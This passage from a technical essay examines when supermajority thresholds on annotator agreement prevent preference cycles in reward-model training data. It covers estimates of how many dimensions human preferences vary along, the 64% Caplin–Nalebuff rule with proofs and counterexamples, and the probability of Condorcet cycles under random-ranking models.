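With four responses per prompt, the dimension bound is useful only if d is 1 or 2. Research on people's values suggests that d is at least 2 for contentious prompts. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries about the model responses they preferred. It used two axes from the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular values, and survival versus self-expression. People varied widely along both, even within the United States. The paper treats these axes as the minimum a preference dataset should capture,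 and notes that human values also vary in other ways.

The most direct estimate is that preferences vary along about six dimensions. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) modeled each user's reward as a weighted sum of shared base rewards. On PRISM, a dataset of feedback from about 1,500 people around the world, adding base rewards beyond the sixth improved predictions only slightly. The singular values of the matrix of users' choices, which measure how much variation each further dimension explains, also leveled off around there.

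But language models generated most of those choices. The original PRISM participants rarely judged the same responses, so Shenfeld and colleagues used models to simulate the users and produce 50 preferences for each prompt. The six dimensions may therefore describe differences between simulated users rather than real ones. The result also depends on the amount of data per user, which was 40 comparisons in this test. Each extra dimension adds another weight to estimate from those comparisons, so a real seventh dimension might not improve predictions.

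*PRISM-X* (2026) also ends up with six dimensions, but this is not independent confirmation, because its researchers set their clustering method to produce six groups. They ran it on contrasts such as "warm" versus "cold", which they had used GPT-5.4 to extract from participants' writing.

Other studies count aspects of quality or features of responses, which is a related but different measure. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) used factor analysis in a pilot study to identify four aspects of quality: task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and trust and safety. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each example into a few recognizable features, on the differences between paired responses. They used 32 features for each of seven datasets, with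 about four active in a typical pair. These features recovered 67% of a full reward model's improvement over chance at predicting which response people chose, and larger feature sets added little accuracy. An earlier version of this work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that 5 to 10 concepts accounted for much of the signal across six datasets.

These counts describe what people respond to overall, but the bound depends on how people differ. If everyone gave all 32 features the same weights, no one would disagree and any threshold would prevent cycles. The number of features that predicts best can also be far from the true number. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* tested its method on simulated raters who liked or disliked each of 13 known features. The method's accuracy hardly fell as the raters became more divided, as long as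 it learned 32 features or more. Using that model's feature count as d would have given more than twice the correct number.

Eldagla and colleagues measured individual differences directly. Their method gives every user the same shared direction plus a personal deviation, then tests whether the deviation helps predict unseen choices. They applied it to PRISM and to Community Alignment, a dataset from the same five-country project as the values survey. On Community Alignment, they used 200 people with a median of 225 comparisons each and allowed between 1 and 20 dimensions. Removing every personal deviation changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The deviations did not help even for people with at least 250 comparisons.

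A method that misses real differences would produce the same result, so Eldagla and colleagues tested the method on data with known differences. On simulated users with conflicting tastes, a user's own direction predicted 91% of choices, compared with 52% for a single shared direction. When they inserted two opposed groups into PRISM's data, accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%. The method can therefore find strong disagreement, at least in the forms they tried. They caution that weaker preferences, or ones the embedding represents differently, could still be present.

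Eldagla and colleagues also found a problem in some earlier evidence for low-dimensional preferences. *LoRe* (2025) assumes that a small number of shared rewards can describe everyone, and fits each person's weights on those rewards. Its released code formatted the preferred response as ordinary text but the rejected one as a Python list, with brackets and quotation marks, so the model could identify the preferred response from the punctuation. After they fixed this, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model it started from.

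I don't think their null result justifies setting d = 1. The shared direction predicts only about 67% of the held-out choices on Community Alignment. Some of the remaining third must be carelessness or near-ties, but some could be differences in taste that the method cannot detect. Movva and colleagues report that personal weights improve predictions on the same dataset. They adjusted the weights of a few interpretable features that they judged subjective, and these adjustments may be easier to learn from limited data than deviations in a large embedding. When Petrova and colleagues had 23,404 people compare 28 models, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55.

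### Small dimensions can still produce cycles

Better data would not fully solve this problem, because estimates of dimension ignore small effects that still count as dimensions in the theorem. Suppose length and formality explain 95% of the variation in what annotators want. Four responses to a prompt might have the same length and formality, so annotators would choose between them on the features behind the remaining 5%. If there are three or more of these features, the annotators could hold rotated rankings and produce a cycle with 75% support for every link. A filter at 66.7%, the correct threshold for two dimensions, would keep the whole cycle. This could happen however weakly people hold these preferences, because the threshold depends only on rankings.

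This situation is probably common, because language models often produce several versions of much the same answer, and developers who control for length or style remove the largest differences. Finding that six dimensions explain most of the variation is therefore evidence that cycles above 85.7% are uncommon, but it does not rule them out.

Developers also cannot make d small by giving the reward model fewer features. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example in which two-thirds of annotators support each link of a cycle among three responses. With one feature, the embedding represents the first and third responses identically, so the model must give them equal scores. This hides the cycle, but the model then predicts an even split on a pair where annotators divide two to one. With a second feature, the embedding distinguishes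 all three responses, and the cycle reappears.

Dong and colleagues prove that the extra loss of any such reward model has two parts, one from distinctions that the embedding erases and the other from preferences that no single score can fit. Under mild conditions, their lower bound on the first part shrinks as the embedding becomes richer, while their lower bound on the second grows. In experiments on ratings of jokes and sushi and on comparisons of chatbot answers, an intermediate number of dimensions often gave the smallest total loss. This is useful for choosing an embedding, but the d in the threshold has to describe the annotators, whose disagreements don't depend on the model's features.

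### Why the worst case may be unusual

Greenberg's threshold is high enough to prevent cycles even when annotators sit at the corners of a simplex, but real opinions may rarely look like that. Crès and Ünver studied a model in which voters have ideal points in a space of n issues, while parties build their platforms from a small number d of ideological dimensions. Every platform therefore lies in a d-dimensional slice of the full space. Voters choose the platform closest to their ideal point, so only the ideal point's projection onto the slice affects their vote.

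They start with the worst case, n + 1 voters at the corners of a simplex, and choose the slice at random, with every orientation equally likely. As the number of issues grows, the projected ideal points become symmetrically distributed around their average. The average position then almost surely becomes unbeatable under simple majority, so the threshold needed approaches 50%.

With 100 issues and 101 voters, for example, the full space requires a threshold of 100/101, or 99%. If all the platforms lie in one plane, Greenberg's theorem lowers this to 66.7%. Symmetry accounts for the rest of the drop, from 66.7% toward 50%. In a perfectly symmetric population, at least as many people are on the average position's side of any dividing line as on the other. The majority therefore never prefers the option farther from the average, so perfect symmetry rules out cycles. Under other assumptions about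 how opinions are spread, the threshold is about 64% in any number of dimensions.

Responses to one prompt may well differ along only a few dimensions. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's responses, sampled from 21 models, differ mostly in style, tone and whether they engage with the question. Community Alignment's responses came from a single model prompted to give four answers with diverse values, and they differ more in topic and content. How developers generate responses thus affects how many dimensions of disagreement their data can contain.

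The assumption of a random slice is harder to accept. Someone who asks a model for answers with diverse values is choosing the directions on which people divide, and opinion may form separate camps along those directions instead of a symmetric cloud. The result also needs many voters, because the symmetry appears only as the numbers of voters and issues both grow. The preferences of five annotators can easily be lopsided by chance, and those of three can still form the corners of a triangle.

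## Where does the 64% figure come from, and when does it hold?

If annotators' preferences form a single cluster of the right shape, a threshold of 1 − 1/e, about 63.2%, rules out every cycle in any number of dimensions. The economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff proved this in two papers, and the name "64% majority rule" comes from rounding the number up. In six dimensions, their threshold is well below the 85.7% given by d/(d + 1). But cycles can still occur at the lower threshold when annotators split into separate groups, whereas d/(d + 1) rules them out for any mix of annotators.

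### The two papers and their formula

Caplin and Nalebuff published the first result in *On 64%-Majority Rule* (1988). Their *Aggregation and Social Choice* (1991) extended it to a much wider class of populations.

Both papers assume that each comparison divides people along a hyperplane, as it does with linear preferences or ideal points. They also restrict how people are distributed over the space of weights or ideal points. The 1988 paper assumes a concave density, whose graph is a single dome, tent or plateau above a convex region. The 1991 paper assumes only that some power of the density is concave.

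Crès and Tvede (2009), in *Production in Incomplete Markets*, apply the 1991 theorem to votes by shareholders and give its exact form. Suppose a population fills a closed, bounded and convex region in d dimensions, and its density f is ν-concave, meaning that f^ν is a concave function. Then no hyperplane through the population's mean leaves more than a share r(d + 1/ν) on one side, where

r(a) = 1 − (a/(a + 1))^a

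A larger ν is a stricter condition. In the limit of infinite ν, the distribution is uniform and the bound is r(d) = 1 − (d/(d + 1))^d. A concave density has ν = 1, which gives r(d + 1). As ν falls to zero, the bound rises to 1 − 1/e and the condition weakens to log-concavity, meaning the logarithm of the density is concave. A log-concave density has one peak, and its tails fall off at least exponentially. Examples include the normal distribution, the exponential distribution and a uniform distribution on any convex region.

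| Dimensions (d) | Uniform on a convex region | Concave density | Log-concave density | Any population, d/(d + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55.6% | 63.2% | 50% |
| 2 | 55.6% | 57.8% | 63.2% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 57.8% | 59.0% | 63.2% | 75% |
| 6 | 60.3% | 60.7% | 63.2% | 85.7% |
| Limit | 63.2% | 63.2% | 63.2% | 100% |

In one dimension a simple majority is enough whatever the distribution, so the shape of the population helps only from two dimensions up.

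Caplin and Nalebuff call their 1991 result a mean voter theorem, by analogy with Black's median voter theorem. In several dimensions, no option beats the mean voter's favorite under a 64% rule. The same reasoning also rules out preference cycles.

### Every large majority includes the mean annotator

The proof rests on an inequality by the mathematician Branko Grünbaum about cutting a convex body through its center of mass. For log-concave populations, it implies that any half-space containing the mean holds at least 1/e of the people, or 36.8%. Fradelizi, Langharst and colleagues (2025), in *Grünbaum's inequality for Gaussian and convex probability measures*, give a short proof, which looks like this for linear preferences:

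1. Take a comparison of A with B, and let v be the features of A minus those of B. An annotator with weights w has a margin X = w · v and prefers A when X is positive. The mean annotator, whose weights w̄ are the population's average, has the average margin, X̄ = w̄ · v.
2. Let F(x) be the share of annotators whose margin is at most x. If the weights have a log-concave distribution, so do the margins, and log F is a concave function. (This step uses a theorem of András Prékopa.)
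3. By Jensen's inequality, a concave function of an average is at least as large as the average of the function. So log F(X̄) is at least the average of log F(X) over all annotators.
4. F(X) is an annotator's percentile rank, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for any continuous distribution. The average of log u for u between 0 and 1 is −1. Hence log F(X̄) ≥ −1, and F(X̄) ≥ 1/e.

At least 36.8% of annotators therefore have a margin no larger than the mean annotator's. If the mean annotator does not prefer A, so that X̄ is zero or negative, those annotators don't prefer A either. A then has at most 63.2% support, and a filter at 1 − 1/e drops the comparison.

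So the filter keeps A over B only if the mean annotator also prefers A to B. The mean annotator ranks responses by a single score, w̄ · φ(y), so every comparison the filter keeps favors the response with the higher score. These comparisons therefore cannot form a cycle.

For a uniform distribution, the same proof works with the power 1/d in place of the logarithm. The function F^(1/d) is concave, and the average of u^(1/d) is d/(d + 1), so at least a fraction (d/(d + 1))^d of annotators have a margin no larger than the mean annotator's.

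The exponential distribution is the extreme case. Fradelizi, Gavalakis and Rapaport (2026) note in *Entropic analogues of Grünbaum's inequality* that in one dimension it is the only log-concave distribution with exactly 1/e (about 36.8%) of its probability above the mean. For example, 63.2% of annotators might mildly prefer the shorter of two answers, while the other 36.8% prefer the longer one, some very strongly. If the margins follow an exponential distribution, the two sides balance and the mean annotator is indifferent.

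This argument also applies to a finite list of responses, whereas Greenberg's theorem guarantees an undominated point only somewhere in a convex set. The mean annotator's favorite response on the list is always undominated, because if another response beat it at the agreement threshold, the mean annotator would have to prefer that response too.

### One reward model for all the surviving comparisons

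With linear preferences, a single reward model satisfies every comparison that passes the filter:

r̄(x, y) = w̄₁ φ₁(x, y) + … + w̄_d φ_d(x, y)

The weights are the same for every prompt, so comparisons from near-identical prompts cannot combine into a cycle either. If 70% of the population would prefer one response to another, r̄ scores the preferred one higher, even if nobody has compared the two yet.

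But training may not recover these weights, because many other weight vectors may satisfy the same surviving comparisons and the loss does not favor the population's average among them. A trained model can therefore fit all the surviving comparisons and still disagree with the mean annotator on new responses.

The comparisons don't fix the scale of each annotator's weights, so the "average" annotator depends on how those weights are scaled. The theorem applies if at least one scaling makes the population log-concave, and the mean annotator under each such scaling agrees with every surviving comparison.

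### A cycle just below the bound

No threshold lower than 1 − (d/(d + 1))^d works for every uniform population. To see this in two dimensions, suppose three responses have these scores for accuracy, brevity and warmth:

| Response | Accuracy | Brevity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Each annotator divides 100% of their attention among the three qualities, and every division is equally likely. Any two weights determine the third, so the possible divisions vary in only two dimensions and form a triangle.

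A is two points worse than B on accuracy and one point better on each of the other two qualities, so an annotator prefers A if accuracy gets less than a third of their attention. By the same arithmetic, annotators prefer B to C if brevity gets less than a third, and C to A if warmth does. The annotators who give a particular quality more than a third occupy one corner of the full triangle. That corner is a smaller triangle with sides two-thirds as long, so it has 4/9 of the area. The other 5/9 of annotators hold the corresponding preference, so each of the three preferences has 55.6% support.

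A filter at 55% keeps this cycle, and one at exactly 5/9 removes it. The mean annotator, who gives each quality equal weight, scores all three responses the same. The construction extends to d + 1 responses in d dimensions, and each link of the cycle then has a share of 1 − (d/(d + 1))^d. This share approaches 63.2% as d grows, so no threshold below 63.2% rules out cycles for log-concave populations of every dimension.

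### When a simple majority is enough

Many log-concave populations need a much lower threshold. For example, simple majority rule produces no cycles when the population is normally distributed, because a normal distribution is symmetric about its mean. This remains true if the features are correlated or annotators vary more on some features than on others, since the distribution is still symmetric.

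Selecting annotators can destroy that symmetry. Suppose a developer hires only people who give the expected answer to all of several test comparisons. Each expected answer restricts a person's weights to a half-space, so the weights of the people who pass lie in an intersection of half-spaces, which is convex. A log-concave population restricted to a convex region is still log-concave, so the 63.2% threshold still holds.

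If the applicants have normally distributed weights, the threshold can be lower. Fradelizi, Langharst and colleagues prove a stronger version of Grünbaum's inequality for a normal distribution restricted to a convex region. Their inequality implies a threshold of 57.5% when half the applicants pass and 60.4% when only a tenth pass. If applicants can pass with one or two mistakes, the region of those who pass may not be convex, and then neither inequality applies.

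### Three camps defeat the 64% rule

Now suppose instead that a third of the annotators judging those three responses care only about accuracy, a third only about brevity and a third only about warmth. The accuracy camp ranks the responses BCA, the brevity camp CAB and the warmth camp ABC. This is Condorcet's cycle, with 66.7% support for every link, so a 64% filter keeps all of it. The mean annotator still scores the responses equally, but no longer belongs to every large majority, because the population has three peaks with nobody between them.

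The cycle survives a 63.2% filter only if the three camps are close to equal in size. Exactly one camp opposes each link, so the largest camp must have less than 36.8% of the annotators. With a split of 40%, 30% and 30%, the weakest link has only 60% support, so the filter breaks the cycle. Two camps that each hold a single ranking cannot produce a cycle, however much they disagree, because the larger one wins every comparison on which they differ. Polarization into two opposed sides is therefore less of a threat than a three-way division.

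The camps must also be tightly clustered. In practice, people who care most about accuracy would differ somewhat in how much they care about it, so suppose each camp is normally distributed around its corner, with the same spread in every direction. The combined population stays log-concave while the centers are no more than two standard deviations apart. Beyond that the theorem no longer applies, but the filter still works at first. At 3.5 standard deviations, each link in this cycle has about 57% support. The support passes 63.2% only when the centers are more than 5.6 standard deviations apart, by which point the camps barely overlap.

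A developer who suspects that most but not all annotators belong to one log-concave group can use a higher threshold. Suppose the preferences of a share p of annotators have a log-concave distribution, and the rest could prefer anything. If a comparison has more than 1 − p/e support, then fewer than p/e of all annotators fail to support it. Even if all of those belong to the main group, they make up less than 1/e of it, so the comparison matches the preference of that group's mean member. A threshold of 1 − p/e therefore rules out cycles whatever the others prefer. This threshold is 66.9% if the main group includes 90% of annotators, 70.6% if it includes 80%, and 81.6% if it includes half. With four responses, the counting bound of 75% is lower than this threshold unless the main group includes more than 68% of annotators.

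Long tails can also raise the threshold, even when the distribution has a single peak. Fradelizi, Langharst and colleagues extend the inequality to such distributions and find that the guarantee weakens as the tails get heavier. In one of their extreme cases, 75% of the population can lie on one side of the mean, and with heavy enough tails that share can come arbitrarily close to 100%. Long tails matter less for linear preferences than for ideal points, because scaling down an extreme annotator's weights doesn't change their votes and may restore log-concavity. But rescaling can't merge the three camps, because their weights point in different directions.

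### What the lower threshold saves

The assumption about shape saves few votes when there are few responses. With three responses, the counting bound is 66.7%, only 3.5 percentage points above the 63.2% threshold (1 − 1/e), and a panel of ten needs seven votes under either. With nine responses, the same panel needs nine votes under the counting bound but seven under the 63.2% threshold. A panel of twenty needs eighteen votes under the counting bound and thirteen under the 63.2% threshold.

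The guarantee also applies to the whole population, not to a small sample from it. Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2019), in *Voting on multiple issues*, describe the Caplin–Nalebuff results as applying to a large number of voters. On a panel of three, two votes make 66.7%, which exceeds the 64% threshold, so three annotators with rotated rankings (ABC, BCA and CAB) produce a cycle even if they come from a population that meets the guarantee's conditions.

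All the comparisons must also involve the same population. In Crès and Tvede's model of a company whose shareholders vote on its production plan, the voters can change with the proposal. If shareholders expect a rival plan to win, those who would lose from it sell shares to those who would gain. The new owners then have enough votes to adopt the plan, which confirms the expectation. In one example, two plans can each defeat the other this way, under rules very close to unanimity. This could not happen with a fixed group of consistent voters, because two plans cannot each have a majority over the other.

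### The election of the Doge

In 1268, Venice introduced a procedure for electing its head of state, the Doge, that required a supermajority. Coggins and Perali (1998) argue in *Sixty-Four Percent Majority Rule in Ducal Venice* that this requirement agreed with Caplin and Nalebuff's formula and contributed to centuries of political stability.

Molinari (2018), in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, describes the ten rounds of the election, in which lotteries alternated with votes. The members left after each lottery elected a larger committee. The final college had 41 members, and a candidate needed 25 votes, or 61.0%. That is slightly below 1 − 1/e, which would require 26 votes, but above the bound for a uniform distribution in up to seven dimensions.

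The Venetian example is weak evidence for the theorem. The proof assumes a large population, but there were only forty-one electors, and three factions of 14, 14 and 13 could have produced a cycle with at least 27 votes on every link. The Venetians did limit one source of factions by allowing each family no more than one member on a committee. But Molinari explains the republic's stability differently, arguing that lotteries and supermajorities gave minorities a better chance of influencing the result. Molinari's model has only two factions, so it doesn't involve cycles.

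### Do annotators form camps?

The evidence so far suggests overlapping groups more than separate camps, but none of it tests log-concavity directly. Eldagla and colleagues' method detected the sharp camps they planted in PRISM but found none in Community Alignment, so sharp camps are unlikely there, though milder ones could still exist.

The age differences that Petrova and colleagues measured were also modest, which suggests groups with somewhat different centers rather than opposite tastes. A single broad distribution could produce the spread of values in the five-country survey, so wide disagreement is not evidence of separate camps. The six groups in *PRISM-X* are not evidence of camps either, because a clustering method set to find six groups will divide even a normal distribution into six.

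Those findings mostly concern broad populations and everyday prompts. Three-way divisions seem more likely on questions where people start from different moral or religious commitments, or when a developer combines separate pools of annotators, such as doctors, lawyers and members of the public. In the second case, the developer knows which pool each annotator belongs to and can compare the pools' agreement shares before combining them.

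Plotting each annotator's estimated weights to test the assumption is biased toward confirming it. An estimate based on a few dozen comparisons contains a lot of random error, which fills the gaps between groups of annotators and can make three peaks look like one.

A better test is to check the theorem's prediction that, if preferences are linear and log-concave, one set of weights satisfies every comparison with more than 63.2% support in the population. A developer could collect judgments from several hundred people on each of a modest number of pairs and keep the pairs whose support is clearly above that level. Linear programming can then determine exactly whether any weights satisfy them all. If none do, the features are missing something people care about, or the population does not have the log-concave shape that the 64% rule requires.

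## How likely are cycles at a given threshold if opinions are drawn at random?

A developer may not need a guarantee against cycles. If one prompt in a thousand contained a cycle at a 60% threshold, a dataset of 100,000 prompts would have about a hundred such prompts, which might be acceptable in exchange for keeping more comparisons. Estimating how often cycles occur requires an assumption about how common each ranking is. Under one well-known assumption, cycles become rare at thresholds barely above one half, but only when there are many responses, and mainly because the threshold then removes almost every comparison.

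### Every division of opinion equally likely

Balasko and Crès (1997), in *The Probability of Condorcet Cycles and Super-Majority Rules*, describe a population by the share of people who hold each of the m! possible rankings of m responses. With three responses there are six rankings, and their shares might be 30%, 25%, 20%, 15%, 7% and 3%. The model treats every division of the population into these shares as equally likely, so the chance of a cycle is the fraction of all possible divisions that produce one.

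Balasko and Crès show that this fraction falls as the threshold t rises, and that it is at most

m! × ((1 − t)/0.4714)^(m!)

The expression in brackets drops below 1 once t passes 52.9%. Its exponent, m!, grows so fast that the bound then falls rapidly toward zero as m increases. The paper concludes that cycles are rare above 53%.

That conclusion does not follow for small m:

| Responses (m) | Rankings (m!) | Bound at 53% | Bound at 54% | Threshold at which the bound reaches 1 in 1,000 |
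|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 88.9% |
| 4 | 24 | 22 | 13 | 69.0% |
| 5 | 120 | 84 | 6.4 | 57.2% |
| 6 | 720 | 85 | 0.00002 | 53.7% |
| 7 | 5,040 | 0.0016 | about 10⁻⁵⁰ | 53.0% |

At a 53% threshold, the bound is at least 1 for three to six responses, so it gives no information. With three responses, the bound falls to one in a thousand only at a threshold of 88.9%, although cycles are already impossible at 66.7%.

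In the blog post *How likely are Condorcet cycles in supermajorities?*, MacIver noticed this problem and simulated the small cases instead. About 6% of the random populations had a majority cycle among three options, and about a quarter of those cycles remained at a 54% threshold. Getting below one cycle in a thousand populations took a threshold of about 59% for three options and 57% for four. The simulation was too slow for five options, but the bound for five is already low enough, at about six in a million for a 59% threshold.

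An exact formula for three responses confirms the simulation. Diss and Pérez-Asurmendi, in *Consistent collective decisions under majorities based on difference of votes*, count the divisions that produce a cycle. In terms of t, their result for a large population is

P(cycle) = 2(2 − 3t)⁵

for thresholds between 1/2 and 2/3, and zero above that. (Their corollary prints the exponent as 3, but their formula for finite panels and their table of values both give 5.) The chance is 6.25% at simple majority, 2.3% at 53%, 1.1% at 55% and 0.06% at 60%. It reaches one in a thousand at 59.4%. A 53% threshold therefore leaves more than a third of three-way cycles in place.

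Diss and Pérez-Asurmendi also cover small panels, treating every combination of rankings as equally likely regardless of who holds which. Three annotators ranking three responses can form 56 combinations, two of which (3.6%) produce cycles. With five annotators, the chance of a cycle is 4.8%. With ten, it is 1.4% if six votes are enough and zero if seven are required. Since six votes is a bare majority and seven already rules out cycles, a probabilistic threshold between them offers no benefit for a panel of ten.

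### Above one half, the comparisons disappear

Tovey's *Probabilities of preferences and cycles with super majority rules* (1997) is a reply to Balasko and Crès in the same journal. In Balasko and Crès's model, cycles become rare for every threshold above 1/2 as the number of options grows, but "for the disappointing reason that preferences are rare".

With m responses, half of the m! possible rankings put A above B, so the support for A over B is the sum of those rankings' shares. The more rankings there are, the more the random differences in their shares average out. The support has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 1/(2√(m! + 1)), which is 18.9 percentage points for three responses, 10 for four, 4.5 for five and 0.7 for seven.

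A 53% filter therefore keeps about 89% of comparisons when there are three responses, 77% when there are four, 51% when there are five and 11% when there are six. With seven, it keeps about one comparison in 50,000. Fewer than one population in 2,000 would have any comparisons left, so the chance of a cycle must be below the bound of 0.0016.

A fixed threshold above 50% also eventually removes every comparison as the panel grows if all rankings are equally likely in the population. Half of the possible rankings favor each response in a pair, so chance alone decides which one a panel prefers. With h annotators, the share who prefer a given response has a standard deviation of 1/(2√h), which is 5 percentage points for a hundred people and half a point for ten thousand. Larger panels therefore bring every share closer to 50%, until none reaches the threshold. The resulting dataset has no cycles,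 but it is empty and can't be used to train a reward model.

Simple majority keeps those comparisons however small the lead, and Tovey finds that the probability of a cycle then tends to 1 instead as the number of options grows. Bell (1981), in *A Random Voting Graph Almost Surely has a Hamiltonian Cycle*, shows the stronger result that, with a large number of options, a single cycle almost surely runs through all of them. With such a cycle, a reward model could not even divide the responses into a better and a worse group without contradicting some majority.

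### A few annotators and many responses

Annotation projects have small panels, the case Liu and colleagues studied. They consider a fixed number of annotators, at least three, who each independently rank m responses, with all m! rankings equally likely. A simple majority decides each pair. They prove that the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂m), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that do not depend on the size of the panel. This probability therefore approaches 1 as the number of responses grows.

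For three annotators, the proof takes only a few lines:

1. Take any three responses. The first annotator can rank them in any order. For a cycle, the second must hold one of the two other rotations of that ranking, which has a chance of 2/6, and the third must hold the remaining one, which has a chance of 1/6. The chance of a cycle is therefore 1/18, or 5.6%.
2. Divide the m responses into separate groups of three. How an annotator orders one group tells us nothing about how they order another, so the groups are independent.
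3. The chance that no group contains a cycle is (17/18)^⌊m/3⌋, which tends to zero.

The chance of a cycle is therefore at least 16% for nine responses, 44% for thirty and 90% for 123. The true figures are higher, because the proof leaves out cycles that span groups. Nine responses contain 84 triples, of which 4.7 would be cycles on average.

Four annotators cannot produce a majority cycle among three responses, so the proof uses groups of four responses, each with only a 1 in 2,304 chance of a cycle. Cycles are rarer than with three annotators partly because four random annotators split two against two on 37.5% of pairs, which leaves those pairs undecided.

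The argument extends to any threshold short of unanimity. With h annotators, every group of h responses has some chance of receiving the h rotated rankings, so a cycle eventually becomes nearly certain as responses are added. But this can take a very large number of responses. If ten annotators must supply nine votes, the chance that a given group of ten responses receives the rotated rankings is below one in 10⁵⁰. This limit gives developers no reason to expect a cycle among the few responses they compare.

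Liu and colleagues also drop the assumption that all rankings are equally likely. In their second version, the Luce model, each response has a positive weight λ. An annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks each later choice from the remaining responses in the same way. The chance of a cycle still tends to 1 if the weights stay between two fixed positive limits.

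Cycles under the Luce model come from the size of the panel, so they are less damaging for reward models than they seem. Under this model, an annotator prefers A to B with probability λ_A/(λ_A + λ_B). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with scores ln λ, so a reward model can fit the population's preferences exactly, and those preferences have no cycles. A small sample of annotators can still produce cycles by chance. If the λ values all differ and the set of responses is fixed, hiring more annotators makes these cycles disappear.

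The bound for this version is also extremely weak at realistic sizes. If no response has more than twice the weight of another, the bound reaches 50% only at about 29,000 responses with three annotators and about 17 million with five. Cycles are surely more common than the bound implies, but the theorem doesn't establish how common.

### How special are equally likely rankings?

In social choice theory, the impartial culture assumption is that each voter's ranking is drawn at random, with all rankings equally likely. Under this assumption, the chance of a cycle among three responses is 8.77% when the number of voters is very large (Harrison-Trainor, 2022).

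If three independent coin flips decided the three pairs, they would form a cycle 25% of the time. The figure is lower because individual rankings are consistent. Someone who prefers A to B has only a one-in-three chance of also preferring B to C, which gives the corresponding leads a correlation of −1/3. In a large panel the leads are normally distributed, and the chance that all three point the same way around the cycle is

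2 × (1/8 − 3 arcsin(1/3)/(4π)) ≈ 0.088

Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003), in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, prove that the impartial culture makes cycles most likely for three options in the limit of infinitely many voters, unless the population's majority preferences are already cyclic. They conjecture that the same holds for more options. In simulations they cite, allowing people to be indifferent lowers the probability of a cycle from 8.8% to 5.6%, and their theorem implies that other departures from the impartial culture would lower it too.

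The impartial culture is so prone to cycles because every pair of options is tied in the population. Tsetlin and colleagues show that if the population's majority preferences are not cyclic and at least one of the three pairs has a clear majority, the chance of a cycle tends to zero as the sample grows. Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman point out in *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule* that an odd number of people with strict rankings can never tie, so an odd-sized sample from a completely tied population always misrepresents it.

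Even the slightest systematic departure from equally likely rankings can change the chance of a cycle in a very large group. List (2001), in *Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles*, gives an example in which one of the six rankings is slightly more common than one in six and another slightly less common. As the number of people grows, the chance of a cycle approaches zero. But if the departures follow Condorcet's pattern, with ABC, BCA and CAB each slightly more common than its reverse, the chance approaches one. List considers the first outcome more typical because its conditions on the probabilities are less restrictive, and because observers rarely find cycles in real votes.

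*The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) allows people to draw their rankings from different distributions, with an adversary choosing each person's distribution from a given set. For a fixed number of options, the chance of a cycle approaches zero as the group grows if no mixture of those distributions contains a majority cycle, where a tie counts as a link in the cycle. If some mixture does contain one, the adversary can keep the chance from approaching zero.

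These results weaken the case that cycles are inevitable, but they depend on large panels. A preference that 51% of people share is only one standard deviation from a tie in a sample of 2,500, and a panel of ten will often show the opposite majority.

Tsetlin and colleagues also show that a finite sample can often contain a cycle when the population has none. Suppose slightly more than half of a population ranks the responses ABC, and slightly less than a quarter holds each of CAB and BCA. About 75% prefer A to B, about 75% prefer B to C, and a bare majority prefers A to C, so the population has no cycle. But nearly half of all panels of 101 people would contain one, because a panel's majority could easily prefer C to A. A 60% threshold would reduce that share to about 2%, and in most panels it would remove only the close comparison between A and C.

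### Random rankings as a baseline

Real annotators share many standards. Most prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, so many comparisons have majorities far above 50%. For those comparisons, the random models overestimate both how likely cycles are and how many comparisons a threshold removes.

The assumption that all rankings are equally likely may still fit some AI responses better than it fits candidates in an election. Developers often sample several answers from one model, and when those answers are nearly interchangeable, people may be almost evenly split on every pair. Chance cycles are most likely on these prompts. A modest threshold also does the least harm there, because a near-tie contains little information about what people want.

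The models are more useful for interpreting a measured cycle rate than for predicting one. Three annotators who ranked responses at random would produce a cycle on one triple in eighteen, on average. A similar rate in real data would therefore not be evidence of cyclic tastes. A much higher rate would suggest that tastes are cyclic or nearly so, or that the individual judgments are inconsistent.

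More annotators can help distinguish a chance cycle from a real one. In a chance cycle, at least one link lacks majority support in the population, and that link will eventually lose its majority as the panel grows. If the population itself is cyclic, every link will keep its majority.

We can't use a random model to show that a threshold such as 60% rules out cycles for a particular group of annotators. Under the uniform model, only 0.06% of possible populations have a three-way cycle at that threshold, but MacIver warns that the uniform distribution does not represent "all populations ever". A developer's annotators are also one population, not redrawn for each prompt. If they form three equal camps with rotated rankings, the same cycle will occur at the 60% threshold on every prompt that divides them that way.

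## Do the guarantees survive the way labels are actually collected?

The theorems assume that the same annotators judge every pair of responses, that no annotator's own preferences contain a cycle, and that we know the agreement shares exactly. Annotation projects often break all three assumptions. Giving different pairs to different people is the most serious failure, because even unanimous labels can then form a cycle. Annotators who contradict themselves raise the safe threshold by only a few points if they are rare. Three to five labels per pair give little evidence about whether support in the whole population exceeds 64% or 75%.

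### How many people judge each pair?

Most preference datasets have between one and five labels per pair. The counts below come from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, *ResponseRank*, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

| Dataset | Labels per pair | Who gives them |
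|---|---|---|
| HH (Anthropic) | 1 | 115 people |
| PRISM | 1 | About 1,500 people |
| Reddit TL;DR (summaries) | 1 for most pairs; 7.6 on average in a small subset | Human labelers |
| MultiPref | 4 | Two domain experts and two crowdworkers, from a pool of 227 |
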